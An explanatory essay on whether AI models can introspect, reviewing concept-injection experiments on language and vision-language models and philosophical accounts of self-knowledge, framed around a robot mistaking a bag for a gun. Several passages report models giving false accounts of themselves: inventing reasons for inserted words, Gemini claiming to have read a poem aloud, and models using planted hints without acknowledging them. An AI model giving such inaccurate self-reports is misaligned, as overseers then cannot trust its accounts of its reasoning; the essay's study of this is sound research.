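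Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best of the nine production models in the study, succeeding about 20 per cent of the time at the best injection strength and layer. The best layer was about two thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials without an injection, the production models never reported one. *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025), Anthropic's summary of the study, reports that the models missed injections that were too weak, and that injections that were too strong made them hallucinate or write incoherently.

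One of these failures resembles a misreading. After a strong injection of "dust", the model wrote that there was a faint speck of dust, as if it had found one in its input. This is a source error, in which a system identifies the content correctly but mistakes where it came from.

Lindsey also tested whether an injection overwrites the input. He gave the models a sentence and injected an unrelated concept at the sentence's tokens. Depending on the prompt, the model had to name the word it was thinking about or copy the sentence. Opus 4.1 could often do both at suitable layers and strengths. However, each prompt specified which source to use, so the model never had to identify where a piece of content came from.

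In another experiment, Lindsey put an unrelated word, such as "bread", into Opus 4.1's previous answer and asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually said the word was an accident. If Lindsey had also injected the concept "bread" into its activations before the word appeared, the model more often accepted the word as intended and sometimes invented a reason for it. Injecting a random other concept had a weaker effect. The model therefore judged whether it had intended a word partly from its earlier activations, and altering those activations could mislead it.

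### Did the models notice the injected concept?

An injection might simply make a model more likely to answer yes to any question. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, found this in Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model than Opus. With a strong injection at the earliest layer, the model seemed to detect injected thoughts with 97.3 per cent accuracy. But the injection raised the score for "yes" relative to "no" by 3.19 on the detection question and by 3.22 on factual questions with the answer no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999. Lindsey ran a similar control on Opus 4.1 and found no increase in yes answers, and *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) also notes that the problem may not arise in larger models.

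Hahami and colleagues then gave the small model a task in which a preference for "yes" could not help. They injected a concept into one of ten sentences and asked the model which one it was. The model chose correctly up to 88 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing, but only when they injected the concept in an early layer. The task resembles filling in the region field of an error record, except that the region is a sentence.

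A model may also detect an injection without being able to identify the injected concept. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) injected 821 concepts into two large open models. At the best layer for each measure, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 53.9 per cent of coherent answers but named the concept correctly in only 13.9 per cent. Of the wrong concepts it named, 74.8 per cent were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without detecting what it is, and that the correct names come from steering. Some yes-bias also remained. In one setting, an injection led Qwen to report feeling as though it had hands in 29 per cent of trials, although it reported injected thoughts more often.

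*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) finds that Gemma-3-27B uses largely separate mechanisms to detect an injected concept and to name it. In later layers, chiefly layer 45 of 62, certain features promote the answer "no" by default. An injection activates many weaker features in earlier layers, which suppress the "no" features and let the model report the injection. When the researchers reset the "no" features to their values without an injection, detection fell from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent. Naming, tested by writing the start of the answer for the model, fell less, from 57.7 to 46.2 per cent.

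A model that answers "no" may still have a trace of the injection in its activations. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while it processed an earlier part of a conversation, then stopped the injection and asked whether one had occurred. The probability of "yes" was 0.3 per cent, compared with 0.2 per cent without an injection. But decoding the activations with the logit lens showed that "yes" became far more likely around layer 60 of 64, then less likely again in the last two or three layers. Adding a document about how a model might access its earlier states raised the probability of "yes" to 39.9 per cent after an injection, but only to 0.8 per cent without one. The same document lowered Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 75.2 to 37.9 per cent, so a prompt that helps one model may not help another.

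Even a correct "yes" may not mean that the model can tell an injection from other disturbances. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) included a "gaslight" condition, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept, but nobody changed its activations directly. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported an injected thought anyway. Even when given the option of blaming the prompt, these models and Gemma-3-27B could not distinguish the two kinds of interference. This too is a source error, because the models attributed a concept from the text to an intervention on their activations.

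Training can greatly improve a model's ability to detect injected concepts. In *Steering Awareness* (Fonseca Rivera and Africa, 2025), it raised Qwen 2.5 32B's detection rate on new concepts from 7.9 to 95.5 per cent. The trained model named 71.2 per cent of them and gave no false alarms. Even though it could detect injections, it was easier to steer towards wrong answers to factual questions, giving them 34.8 per cent of the time, compared with 21.2 per cent before training.

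A trained model may also learn to give correct reports without relying on the state it is describing. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) found that reports were accurate after ordinary training but failed when researchers intervened on the internal state. Training with such interventions made the reports depend on that state, but the effect did not extend to layers or neurons left out of the training.

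### Keeping track of sources without injection

Vision-language models (VLMs) can often tell image content from text content when both arrive through the normal input. In *Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2026) gave 11 VLMs a picture with a mismatched caption and asked what was in one or the other. Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B were almost always right. Many VLMs receive special tokens that mark where the image begins and ends. Removing these markers or swapping them with the caption's label made the three models tested this way less accurate, but they still favoured the correct source. Image and text tokens have such different activations that a simple probe separated them perfectly before the language model had processed either. If a VLM recognises an image partly by the form of its tokens, it may mistake a concept that someone adds to those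 tokens for part of the image.

A model can also confuse its own words with a user's. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) had six text models copy some word pairs and complete others by adding a second word of their own. When tested immediately, the models always recognised the words they had produced. After a delay, and without feedback, they correctly classified 76 per cent of the supplied words but only 38 per cent of their own.

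These errors arose without any change to the activations. In the immediate test, the best predictor of a source error was whether the model had miscopied the supplied word. This result is hard to interpret because a model that was supposed to copy "river" but wrote "lake" had in a sense produced "lake" itself. Answering that the word was its own would count as an error under the study's scoring, although it might be accurate.

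### Three questions about one picture

Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Did I See It or Think It?*, combined concept injection with images in November 2026. The prompt explained that an experimenter might inject a thought and that such a thought "is separate from the image you are shown". The model then filled in three fields:

- **SEEN:** the main object in the image, or "nothing".
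- **INJECTED:** yes or no.
- **THOUGHT:** the injected concept, or "none".

The researchers compared five conditions, where X is the concept being tested and Y is an unrelated object:

| Condition | Picture | Added to the activations |
|---|---|---|
| No injection | Neutral pattern or X | Nothing |
| Injected thought | Plain grey | X, while the model writes its answer |
| Conflict | Y | X, while the model writes its answer |
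| Injection into the image | Plain grey in the main tests | X, at the image tokens |
| Random direction | Plain grey | A direction with no known meaning |

The size of activations varies between layers, so the researchers scaled each injection to the activations it changed:

h′ = h + α × ‖h‖ × v̂

Here ‖h‖ is the length of h as a vector, and v̂ is the concept direction scaled to length 1. An α of 0.2 therefore adds a vector one fifth as long as the original activations. In Gemma-3-27B, the unscaled concept vectors were about 20 times as long at layer 41 as at layer 21, so comparing layers would have been hard without this correction.

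A trial counted as a clean identification if the model answered yes under INJECTED, named X under THOUGHT and did not name X under SEEN. The researchers used 50 concepts to choose a layer and strength for each model and reserved another 100 to check the choice. Gemma-3-27B did best at layer 37 with α = 0.2, where it cleanly identified 34.7 per cent of all 150 concepts and 33.0 per cent of the reserved ones. It reported an injection in only 3 of the 972 trials that had none, and never in response to random directions.

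The researchers measured the effect of steering alone by making the same injections but asking only for the main object and the first word that came to mind. Gemma gave the exact name of the concept in 3.3 per cent of these trials, compared with 31.3 per cent when the prompt asked about injected thoughts. The injections also never changed a correct "no" to "yes" on 100 unrelated questions. These controls make a general preference for "yes" an unlikely explanation. The steering comparison is less certain because it used only one wording, and wording mattered a great deal elsewhere in the study.

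None of the other five models showed the same ability. The table counts only exact names, so that the two naming columns are comparable.

| Model | Reported an injection | Named X cleanly | Named X under steering alone | Reported X as seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 44.7% | 31.3% | 3.3% | 22.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 28.0% | 6.0% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.7% | 0.7% | 21.3% | 1.3% |
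| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61.3% | 3.3% | 8.7% | 0.0% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 8.7% | 0.7% | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30.0% | 5.3% | Not measurable | 48.7% |

Qwen3-VL-8B reported more injections than Gemma but could rarely name them, which is the same pattern Lederman and Mahowald had found in text. LLaVA did not follow the format of the steering prompt, so its naming rate has no baseline. LLaVA also reported an injection for 21.3 per cent of the random directions.

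### When an injected thought becomes something seen

Stronger injections made Gemma more likely to report the concept as something it saw, rather than as a thought, although the picture was plain grey. It never did this at half the usual strength, but did so in 22.7 per cent of trials at the usual strength and 51 per cent at double strength.

When the picture showed an unrelated object, Gemma usually named that object correctly, but it reported an injection in only 15.3 per cent of trials, down from 44.7. Clean identification fell from 34.7 to 2.7 per cent, and with ordinary photographs it fell from 41.7 to 1.9 per cent. Injecting at layer 33 instead of 37 avoided the fall in detection, but Gemma still got both sources right in only about 9 per cent of trials. In one of these, it reported seeing a laptop and thinking of an airplane. LLaVA, by contrast, cleanly identified more injected concepts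 when a real object was present (16.0 per cent, up from 6.7), possibly because the object gave it something else to write under SEEN.

When the picture showed the injected concept, Gemma at layer 37 reported it as both seen and injected only about 1 per cent of the time. This could matter for natural hallucinations, because the objects a model predicts in a scene usually fit that scene.

The prompt mattered almost as much as the picture. Removing the sentence that separated thoughts from images reduced clean identification to 10.0 per cent and raised the share of concepts reported as seen from 23 to 65 per cent. Asking about the injection before asking what the model saw reduced clean identification to zero. With a paraphrased prompt and no injection, Gemma reported an injected thought for 93 per cent of object pictures. The thoughts it reported were associations with the picture, such as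 "temptation" for an apple and "loyalty" for a dog.

Gemma almost never recognised a concept as injected when the researchers put it into the image tokens. They used directions computed from pictures because those computed from text did not make Gemma report the concept there. At layer 21, Gemma reported seeing the concept in 47 to 49 per cent of trials and reported an injection in at most 2 per cent. When the researchers injected the concept inside the vision encoder, before the language model, Gemma falsely reported seeing it in up to 43 per cent of trials and never reported an injection. Random directions at the image tokens instead led Gemma to report an injection in up to 46 per cent of trials, though at four times the strength. Gemma could therefore react to a meaningless disturbance in the image tokens, but it treated injected concepts as part of the picture.

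### Why the thought reports disappear

A concept might be missing from the THOUGHT field because the model failed to report it or because it had already treated the concept as something it saw. To separate these cases, the researchers looked for a direction that controlled whether Gemma reported an injection. They took only trials with an injection, split them in half by how strongly Gemma favoured "yes" over "no", and computed the difference between the two halves' average activations at layer 45. They then added this direction in trials with other concepts.

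When the prompt asked about the injection first, adding the direction raised clean identification from zero to 38.7 per cent and caused one false alarm on 12 neutral pictures. Since Gemma now named the right concepts, it must have had the information before without reporting it. With an introduction adapted from Lindsey's study, the direction raised the share of yes answers to 39 per cent, but clean identification reached only 2.7 per cent. In 49 per cent of these trials, Gemma still said it had seen the concept, so the problem there was that it assigned the concept to the wrong source. The direction was not a reliable remedy, because with the standard prompt it raised false alarms to 83 per cent, and the thoughts Gemma reported included "apple" and "happiness".

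The researchers also found roughly where in the network a visible object interferes. In conflict trials, they replaced the activations of the image tokens with those from a grey picture, starting at different layers. Clean identification returned to about 33 per cent when the replacement started at layer 5 or 15, but stayed below 3 per cent when it started at layer 25 or later. Text tokens must therefore take in the interfering information between layers 15 and 25.

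In the later replacements, Gemma reported seeing the injected concept in 69 to 77 per cent of trials. One explanation is that Gemma had already registered that the picture contained an object, and the injected concept then determined which object it reported. The researchers suggest a similar explanation, but they did not directly measure a representation of whether an object was present.

### Injected objects in ordinary captions

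The same interventions can make a model mention absent objects in ordinary descriptions. The researchers asked Gemma for one-sentence captions of 108 photographs, without mentioning thoughts or injections. Without an injection, none of the captions mentioned X, an object absent from the photograph. When X was injected while the model wrote its answer, it appeared in 5 per cent of captions at the usual strength and 42 per cent at double strength. When a visual direction for X was injected into the image tokens, it appeared in 87 per cent.

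When the researchers asked directly whether X was in the photograph, Gemma said yes in 7 per cent of cases without an injection and in 12 to 19 per cent with one. So on at least 68 per cent of the photographs, Gemma would mention the object in a caption but deny its presence when asked. Injecting unrelated or random directions raised the rate of yes answers by similar amounts.

### How source errors affect an error record

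At Kenwood, the software attributed its reading to the right source, the camera image, but got the content wrong. A source error is different because the model identifies the content correctly. However, once the model reports an injected pizza as something it saw, it has made a false claim about the photograph. An accurate record of the error might be:

```
region:           none
assigned:         "pizza"
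correct:          no pizza there
suspected cause:  content did not come from the image
```

A system that mistakes an injected thought of a pizza for something it saw has only normal access to its reading, in McDermott's sense. Its record of where the content came from therefore gives it no reason to put "pizza" in quotation marks. The opposite error can spoil a correct reading, because a system that mistakes a real object for an injected thought might delete it from its description.

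A system can still correct a source error if it has another way to check the reading, such as comparing its caption with its answers to direct questions about each object. For Gemma, this might expose most of the injected objects while keeping nearly all the real ones, since the model answered yes for 96 per cent of the objects that were present. Nobody has tested this within a single conversation.

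Gemma also seems to rely on the picture when it judges its own answers. The researchers repeated Lindsey's "bread" experiment with images, writing a wrong object into Gemma's answer and asking whether Gemma had intended to say it. Gemma rejected 99 per cent of these answers. When the researchers first injected the wrong object into its activations, it still accepted at most 1.3 per cent. False evidence in its activations therefore rarely misled Gemma, but the result also suggests that it was checking whether the answer fitted the image, not remembering where the answer came from.

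### From injected concepts to natural misreadings

The main limit of all these experiments is that injected concepts differ from natural misreadings. An experimenter adds a concept suddenly, often at a single layer, and usually chooses one unrelated to the input. A natural misreading develops from the input and the model's own processing, so it may leave nothing unusual to detect. Gemma hardly ever flagged the meaningful injections at the image tokens, which suggests that this difference matters. If models detect injections mainly as anomalies, their success rates may be a poor guide to how well they detect errors that fit the scene.

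The closest natural parallel is a hallucination caused by expectation, like the microwave in the kitchen photograph. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues treat their caption results as evidence of one way such errors could arise, but leave open whether natural hallucinations arise that way.

An experiment could connect the two by testing natural and injected errors in the same model:

1. Collect descriptions in which the model mentions an object that is absent without any injection, mentions the same object correctly in another photograph, or mentions it because of an injection.
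2. Choose cases in which the object's direction is about equally strong in the activations, so that strength alone cannot separate the groups.
3. Show the model its finished description and ask, for each object, whether it came from the image.
4. Keep the description fixed, reduce the object's direction in the activations, and ask again. As a control, make a random change of the same size.

The model would pass if it marked the natural hallucinations as not coming from the image more often than it marked the real objects that way, and if its answers changed with the object's direction but not with the random change. If it could mark only the injected objects, it would have learned to notice interference with its activations, which would not help it report the microwave.

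## Do such reports count as self-knowledge?

Suppose a patrol robot's camera shows a student holding something shiny, and the robot's detector labels it "gun". The robot moves closer, the detector labels the same object "bag", and the robot says, "I took the bag for a gun." The statement is true, but philosophers disagree about whether the robot would know something about itself or would only have made a correct statement about a machine that happens to be the one speaking.

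When a robot reports that it mistook a bag for a gun, its claim that the object is a bag is about the world, so no one counts it as self-knowledge. The correct interpretation in an error record is therefore ordinary knowledge, wherever it comes from. The dispute is about "I took it for a gun", which describes an earlier state of the robot. People often add a third claim about what caused that state, such as "because of the glare on the foil", but a system can know what it took the bag for without knowing why.

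### Being right for the right reason

On the functional view, a report counts as self-knowledge if it is accurate and was caused by the state it describes. McDermott's introspective access fits this view, because the robot only has to treat its detector's output, "gun", as information about the detector. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) similarly define a language model's self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism that is causally linked to the report. They call this definition lightweight because it drops the traditional requirements that self-knowledge be direct and come from access nobody else has. Some theorists doubt that even humans meet these requirements, and think that people understand themselves with the same theory of mind they apply to others.

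An example from Comșa and Shanahan shows what the causal condition excludes. They asked Gemini Pro 1.5 to write a short poem about elephants and describe its writing process. The model listed brainstorming, imagery and revision, and claimed to have read the poem aloud several times, which it could not do. They conclude that it was most likely imitating how people describe their own writing.

In the other example, Gemini Pro 1.0 wrote a sentence about elephants and then judged whether its sampling temperature was high or low. A higher temperature makes the choice of words more random. The model correctly answered "low" after a plain sentence about the largest land animals and "high" after one about "relentless hordes" and "quivering scents". Comșa and Shanahan accept this as a minimal case of introspection because the temperature shaped the sentence, which in turn led to the answer.

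By this standard, the patrol robot's report counts as self-knowledge if changing the stored label from "gun" to "phone" would change the report. An apology that a VLM produces whether or not it misread the image would not count, because it would be correct only by luck.

Engineers can test the functional view, and it covers what a perception tuner needs to repair a detector. But it may be too broad. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, imagine an experimenter who takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake up. The person reads it and reports a fever. The report is accurate and caused by the fever, but intuitively it is not introspection.

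Extra conditions could exclude the thermometer. Lindsey requires a report to be accurate and to depend on the state it describes, but also requires this connection to run inside the model, not through anything the model has already written. The model must also register the fact about itself internally before or while it reports it. The patrol robot could meet the internal-connection condition by reading the label from its memory, but not by listening to a recording of itself shouting "gun".

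### Doing better than an outsider

Song and colleagues object that anyone in the room could have read the thermometer. They define introspection as a process that gives information about a system's internal states more reliably than any process that uses the same amount of computation or less and is available to a third party without special knowledge. The system may still make mistakes, as long as an outsider could not do as well with the same effort. If an outsider could, there would be no practical reason to ask the system instead of an external evaluator.

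Their experiments suggest that models' temperature reports fail this test. They had GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash write sentences at 21 temperatures between 0 and 2. The prompts asked for a factual sentence, a crazy one or just a sentence, about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game). Whatever the temperature, the models nearly always reported a high one after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence. In a second experiment, the models judged both their own sentences and those of other models. They did no better than chance on either, and no model had an advantage when judging itself.

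*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) illustrates privileged access with hunger. You know whether you are hungry without observing yourself, while someone else has to rely on your face, your words or physiological measurements. The paper's definition of strict privileged access limits the outside observer to the model's input and output text. A model has this access to a quantity if that observer cannot reliably recover it, but the model can because its internal states encode it.

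The patrol robot passes both tests if it did not announce its first label. A bystander who saw the student, the bag and the robot would have no easy way to discover that the detector had output "gun", whereas the robot can look up the label in one step. But if the robot had announced the gun, the bystander could report the misreading just as well, and the robot would fail. This is odd, because when a person shouts "Gun!" and then sees the bag, they still seem to have their own way of knowing what they thought. Song and colleagues could reply that they are defining the feature that makes introspection useful, and that the robot's report adds little once an alert is public.

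Evidence for privileged access in language models is mixed. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations. It did so more accurately than a second model trained on the first one's behaviour. Comșa and Shanahan note that the effect was small and held only for short tasks. Models showed no such advantage when judging whether sentences were grammatical. According to *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), similarity between models largely explained the apparent advantage of asking the same model.

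Aoki and colleagues tested whether models could use privileged access to control their activations. In each session, a model had to repeat one fixed sentence 50 times while trying to raise a score. The researchers did not tell the model that a probe computed the score from its activations, for example from how strongly they represented positive sentiment. At the middle layer, the sentiment reading rose whether the researchers rewarded positive activations, rewarded negative ones or gave random scores. Across four models and three datasets, some effects were statistically significant but small and inconsistent. This is only indirect evidence about misreadings, because a system might be able to report a state it cannot control.

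A direct test for misreadings could follow Binder and colleagues' design. One VLM would describe photographs, and then it and a second VLM would each mark the errors in the descriptions. The second model would first train on many of the first model's errors to learn their patterns. If the first model found more of its own errors, and was not simply better at interpreting photographs in general, it would probably be using information that was in neither the photographs nor the descriptions. Without the second model for comparison, a high score would show only that the errors could be found.

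*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* instead proposes looking for a mechanism, by checking whether a model's decision and its report about that decision share computational structure. By this criterion, the robot's report could count as introspective even after the robot had announced the gun, because the criterion does not depend on what a bystander knows.

### Looking outward to learn what one thinks

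Both views so far treat self-knowledge as information about an inner state. Gareth Evans, a British philosopher, argued in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982) that people usually learn what they believe by considering the world. If someone asks whether you think there will be a third world war, you weigh the same evidence as you would if they had asked whether there will be one. Philosophers call this transparency. Alex Byrne developed the idea in *Transparency and Self-Knowledge* (2018), with a rule that Kammerer and Frankish (2023), in *What forms could introspective systems take?*, summarise roughly as follows:

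If *p*, believe that you believe that *p*.

Anyone who follows the rule already takes *p* to be true, so the conclusion that they believe *p* is correct even when *p* is false. When the patrol robot detects a gun, it can correctly conclude "I believe there is a gun" even if it is wrong about the bag. Byrne can therefore explain why people are so reliable about their own beliefs without positing an inner eye. They need only the concept of belief and their ordinary ways of finding out about the world.

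The same feature makes a misreading hard to recognize while it lasts. As long as the robot takes the object for a gun, it will reach the same answer each time it considers the object. It can conclude that it believes there is a gun, but not that it is mistaken. Once it has changed its mind, the rule gives "I believe there is a bag". This is also true, but it leaves out the error. To say "I took the bag for a gun", the robot needs a memory of its earlier belief, which the rule does not supply.

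Evans had a separate account of how people know what their perceptions present to them. A person judges what is in front of them, setting aside anything they know from other sources, and then prefixes the judgment with "it seems to me as though". Someone who knows about refraction can report in this way that a straight stick in water looks bent. The patrol robot could do the same if its detector still output "gun" after a person corrected the robot, because it could report that output without endorsing it. But if the new evidence also changes the detector's output, the old appearance is gone, and the robot would again have to rely on memory to report it.

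This suggests how a VLM can go wrong when asked what it saw earlier. The image is still available, so the model can look again, recognise the bag and answer that it saw a bag. Gemma may have done something similar when it rejected the wrong answers that researchers had written for it, since it seemed to check them against the picture. Looking outward at the image is a good way to find a current answer, but it can leave a past misreading out of the report.

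It can also be unclear whether an outward-looking report is about the system at all. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* gives the example of a creature that has learned to make a sound when it sees red. The creature could be responding to a red apple or to the redness of its own experience, and its behaviour might be the same either way. A defender of transparency can accept that both responses start with the apple, but say that only a creature with a concept of belief or appearance then makes a claim about itself.

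### Whose misreading was it?

Zakharova, in *Missing the Subject*, argues that language models do not introspect even if their reports accurately track their internal states. Her first reason is that introspection takes time and needs a subject who persists through it. Separate parts of a model, possibly in different data centres, can process different steps of a chat, even though the chat may look like a conversation with one continuing person. The main connection between the steps is the text of the conversation, which the system rereads at each turn. Her standard comes from Derek Parfit, who thought that a person persists through overlapping chains of memories, beliefs and desires with the right kind of cause. She argues that rereading a transcript does not provide this.

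She compares the model's apparent self-reports to the diary of a fictional character. However detailed the diary is, the character does not exist and so has not introspected. The author exists, but probably did not invent the diary by introspecting.

Comșa and Shanahan recognise part of this problem. Any language model could continue another model's conversation as if it had been the speaker. They therefore asked for the sentence and the temperature report in a single response, which they treat as the work of one entity.

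Zakharova's second reason, which does not depend on persistence, is that a model estimating its temperature from a sentence could have done the same with another model's sentence. It could therefore reasonably ask whether the high temperature it inferred was its own. Philosophers such as Sydney Shoemaker have held that introspective judgements are immune to this kind of mistake, called error through misidentification. You may be wrong about whether you are hungry or just anxious, but you can't notice the hunger from the inside and wonder whether it is someone else's. Zakharova compares the model to a person who reads a confused paragraph and infers that the writer was anxious. The inference works equally well whether or not the reader wrote the paragraph.

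This argument is strong against a VLM that learns about its misreading from a transcript. A user could paste in another model's description, and the VLM might apologise for an error it never made. The patrol robot may be better protected. Evans thought that immunity comes from the source of the information, and that some sources provide information only about the person who has them. If only the robot's own detector can write to part of its memory, any label there is its own, and the robot does not have to work out whose it is. If a fleet of robots shares one store, each entry needs a name or number, and the robot can pick the wrong one.

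Engineers can still connect the wrong detector to the memory. Evans held that a person who seems to remember someone else's past has only "quasi-memory". By the same reasoning, the robot would have only quasi-access to its own misreading, although its report might sound exactly the same. Immunity therefore depends on how the system is wired, and users cannot confirm it from the report alone.

One can also answer the first objection by pointing out that the robot has one body, one detector and a memory that links its readings over time. Whether this amounts to the psychological continuity that Zakharova requires depends on whether the robot's states count as psychological at all. But an error record requires only a few seconds of reliable memory.

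*Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* raises the further problem that language models learn mainly from text in which "I" refers to somebody else. If a model is continuing a forum thread in which someone describes their mental imagery, its own internal states are irrelevant to what that person would write next. A model could therefore have some ability to introspect without ever connecting it to the "I" in its text. The essay also warns that training a model on one introspective task need not give it a general ability to introspect, so a model that learned to report mistaken colours might not be able to report mistaken counts.

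### Introspection that does not resemble ours

Some of these objections assume that machine introspection must work as it does in people. Kammerer and Frankish instead start from what a mind could do, and define introspection as a process by which a system represents its own current mental states in a way that lets it use the information to control its behaviour as it acts. The process can be an inference, and the system need not represent the states *as* mental states.

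Kammerer and Frankish then describe how such processes could vary. A process can be direct, as when mercury in a thermometer responds to heat, or indirect, as when a phone's weather app shows the outside temperature after a long chain of steps. Its outputs can resemble beliefs or sensations, and the rest of the mind may or may not be able to change how it works. The patrol robot's access to its detector would be direct, belief-like and rather rigid. A robot that used a map like those IVOA produces to shade the doubtful parts of its camera image would have something closer to a sensation of its own unreliability.

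Systems can also differ in what they notice about themselves. Kammerer and Frankish observe that people cannot tell by introspection when they formed a particular belief, although a computer can easily track when someone changed a file. The patrol robot could therefore track, to the millisecond, when it started and stopped mistaking the bag for a gun. Another of their imaginary creatures, the "neuralist", experiences its states in the vocabulary of brain science. A machine of this kind might report a misreading as a pattern of activations, which a police officer would find baffling even though an engineer could use it.

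Under the definition, a scientist who infers their own mental states from a brain scan is not introspecting, partly because such methods are usually too slow to guide current behaviour. Speed is less of an obstacle for a machine. If a probe reads the network's activations within milliseconds and the robot uses the result to withhold an alert, the probe could be one of the robot's introspective devices.

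Zakharova's third objection is that Kammerer and Frankish's definition includes too much. A smart heating system monitors the temperature in several rooms, adjusts itself and sends updates to a phone, but nobody thinks it introspects. Kammerer and Frankish can answer that room temperatures are not mental states. Zakharova replies that the monitoring mechanism could be the same in both cases, so the definition does not identify what is special about introspection. She is right that it does not capture the traditional concept, but they do not claim that it does. They invite readers who object to the word to use "introspection*" instead. Their framework describes what the patrol robot can find out about its misreading, and how, but leaves open what to call this ability.

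### What a stated cause is worth

If the robot adds "because of the glare on the foil", it is making a claim about its own processing. In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), Daniel Dennett discussed how detailed such a claim should be, using the example of Shakey, a robot that researchers at the Stanford Research Institute built in the late 1960s. Shakey moved around rooms containing large, simple objects such as boxes and pyramids. Its software found the boundaries between light and dark in the camera image, turned them into a line drawing and examined the corners where lines met. Visitors could watch the drawing on a screen, but Shakey didn't need the screen because its programs worked on the numbers that represented the image.

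Dennett imagined asking Shakey how it told boxes from pyramids. Its designers could have given it any of three kinds of answer:

- It scans long sequences of zeros and ones from its camera for certain patterns.
- It finds the boundaries between light and dark, draws lines around them in its "mind's eye" and looks for certain corners, such as a Y shape.
- It does not know how it does it, and some things just look boxy.

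All three could describe the same process. Which one Shakey gave would depend on how much access its designers had given its language software to its vision software. The patrol robot could likewise list filter outputs, mention a bright edge that resembled a barrel, or say that the thing just looked like a gun. The last answer is the least useful for repairs, but it may be the most honest if the robot's language software receives only the final label. In that case, the software would have to guess to give the middle answer.

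People make such guesses without realising it. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a study in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but 12 per cent of shoppers chose the leftmost pair, 17 and 31 per cent chose the next two, and 40 per cent chose the rightmost. No one mentioned position as a reason unprompted, and when the researchers asked about it, almost all the shoppers denied that it had mattered.

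In another study, students memorised pairs of words. Those who had learned "ocean–moon" were more likely to name Tide when later asked for a brand of detergent. They explained the choice by saying, for example, that Tide was the best-known brand or that they liked the box. Nisbett and Wilson then had outsiders guess which word pairs would influence which answers. The outsiders' guesses matched the students' beliefs about what had influenced them, but neither matched the actual influences. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour with general theories about plausible causes, which an observer can apply equally well.

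Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that such experiments often detect a cause only by comparing groups, so no single participant could have observed it. A shopper who sees the stockings in one arrangement cannot know what they would have chosen in another. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people have private knowledge of much of what is in their minds, such as their sensations and plans, but disputed that people have such knowledge of the processes behind it.

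For the robot, this means that "I took the bag for a gun" can be self-knowledge, while "because of the glare" is a guess that any bystander might make. Language models' accounts of themselves raise similar worries. *Agentic Large Language Models* summarises experiments in which researchers planted hints about the answer in a prompt. The models used the hints but acknowledged them in only a minority of their written reasoning. Gemini's claim to have read its poem aloud is a more obvious case of a plausible but false account.

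Each theory sets a different standard for the stated cause. On the functional view, the glare must have caused the misreading, and the fact that it did must have influenced the report. On the privileged-access view, the robot would have to identify the causes of its errors more reliably than an equally well-informed outsider could. Nisbett and Wilson's participants failed that test. Transparency helps little, because looking at the bag again may reveal glare but not whether the glare contributed to the misreading. Zakharova would regard an inference from the scene as the wrong kind of information.

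Unlike the shoppers, a robot can repeat the event. It could remove the glare from its stored image, run the same detector again and check whether the label changed to "bag". It should also brighten or darken an unrelated part of the image by the same amount, to check whether any alteration would change the label. This would be much better evidence than a plausible story. But an engineer with the same image and detector could run the same test just as easily, so by Song and colleagues' definition the robot would be experimenting on itself rather than introspecting.

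### Verdicts that come from a monitor or a person

A report may also depend on something outside the detector, such as a monitor. Daftry and colleagues counted their drone's monitor as part of the drone, so on their view its warnings were the drone's own. McDermott's practical answer is that the robot is whatever we are talking to when we talk to it. That does not settle whether the monitor is part of the robot, because the part that speaks could be using the monitor as a source of advice. Similarly, a person who reads their pulse from a watch they are wearing is not introspecting.

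The monitor's location seems less useful to know than how the robot uses its verdict and what input the monitor receives. The robot may be able to use the verdict directly, for example to withdraw an alert, or it may have to interpret it like a message from someone else. If the monitor receives only the camera image, as the drone's did, an outsider with the same image could run a copy of it. A monitor that receives the detector's label and activations can detect something about the event itself. If it also controls what the robot asserts, there is little reason to deny that its verdict is the robot's own, even if another company wrote the software.

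If a person corrects a robot by saying "That's a bag", the robot learns only about the world. It can combine this with its own record of having classified the object as a gun, and report the misreading. The person's help doesn't make the robot's knowledge of what it took the bag for any less its own. But if the person says "You took that bag for a gun" and the robot has kept no record, it can only repeat what it was told. It then knows something about itself in the way that adults know from their parents what frightened them as infants.

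The table applies three of the conditions to the same sentence produced in different ways. In the middle column, the outsider sees what the camera sees and reads or hears whatever the system has said.

| Origin of "I took the bag for a gun" | Accurate and caused by the state? | Better than an outsider? | Immune to misidentification? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot reads a stored label that it never announced | Yes | Yes | Yes, if only its own detector can store labels there |
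| A VLM rereads "gun" in its own transcript | Yes | No | No |
| A person identifies the bag, and the robot recalls its unannounced label | Yes | Yes | Yes, on the same condition |
| A person describes the whole misreading, and the robot repeats it | Arguably, as with the thermometer | No | No |

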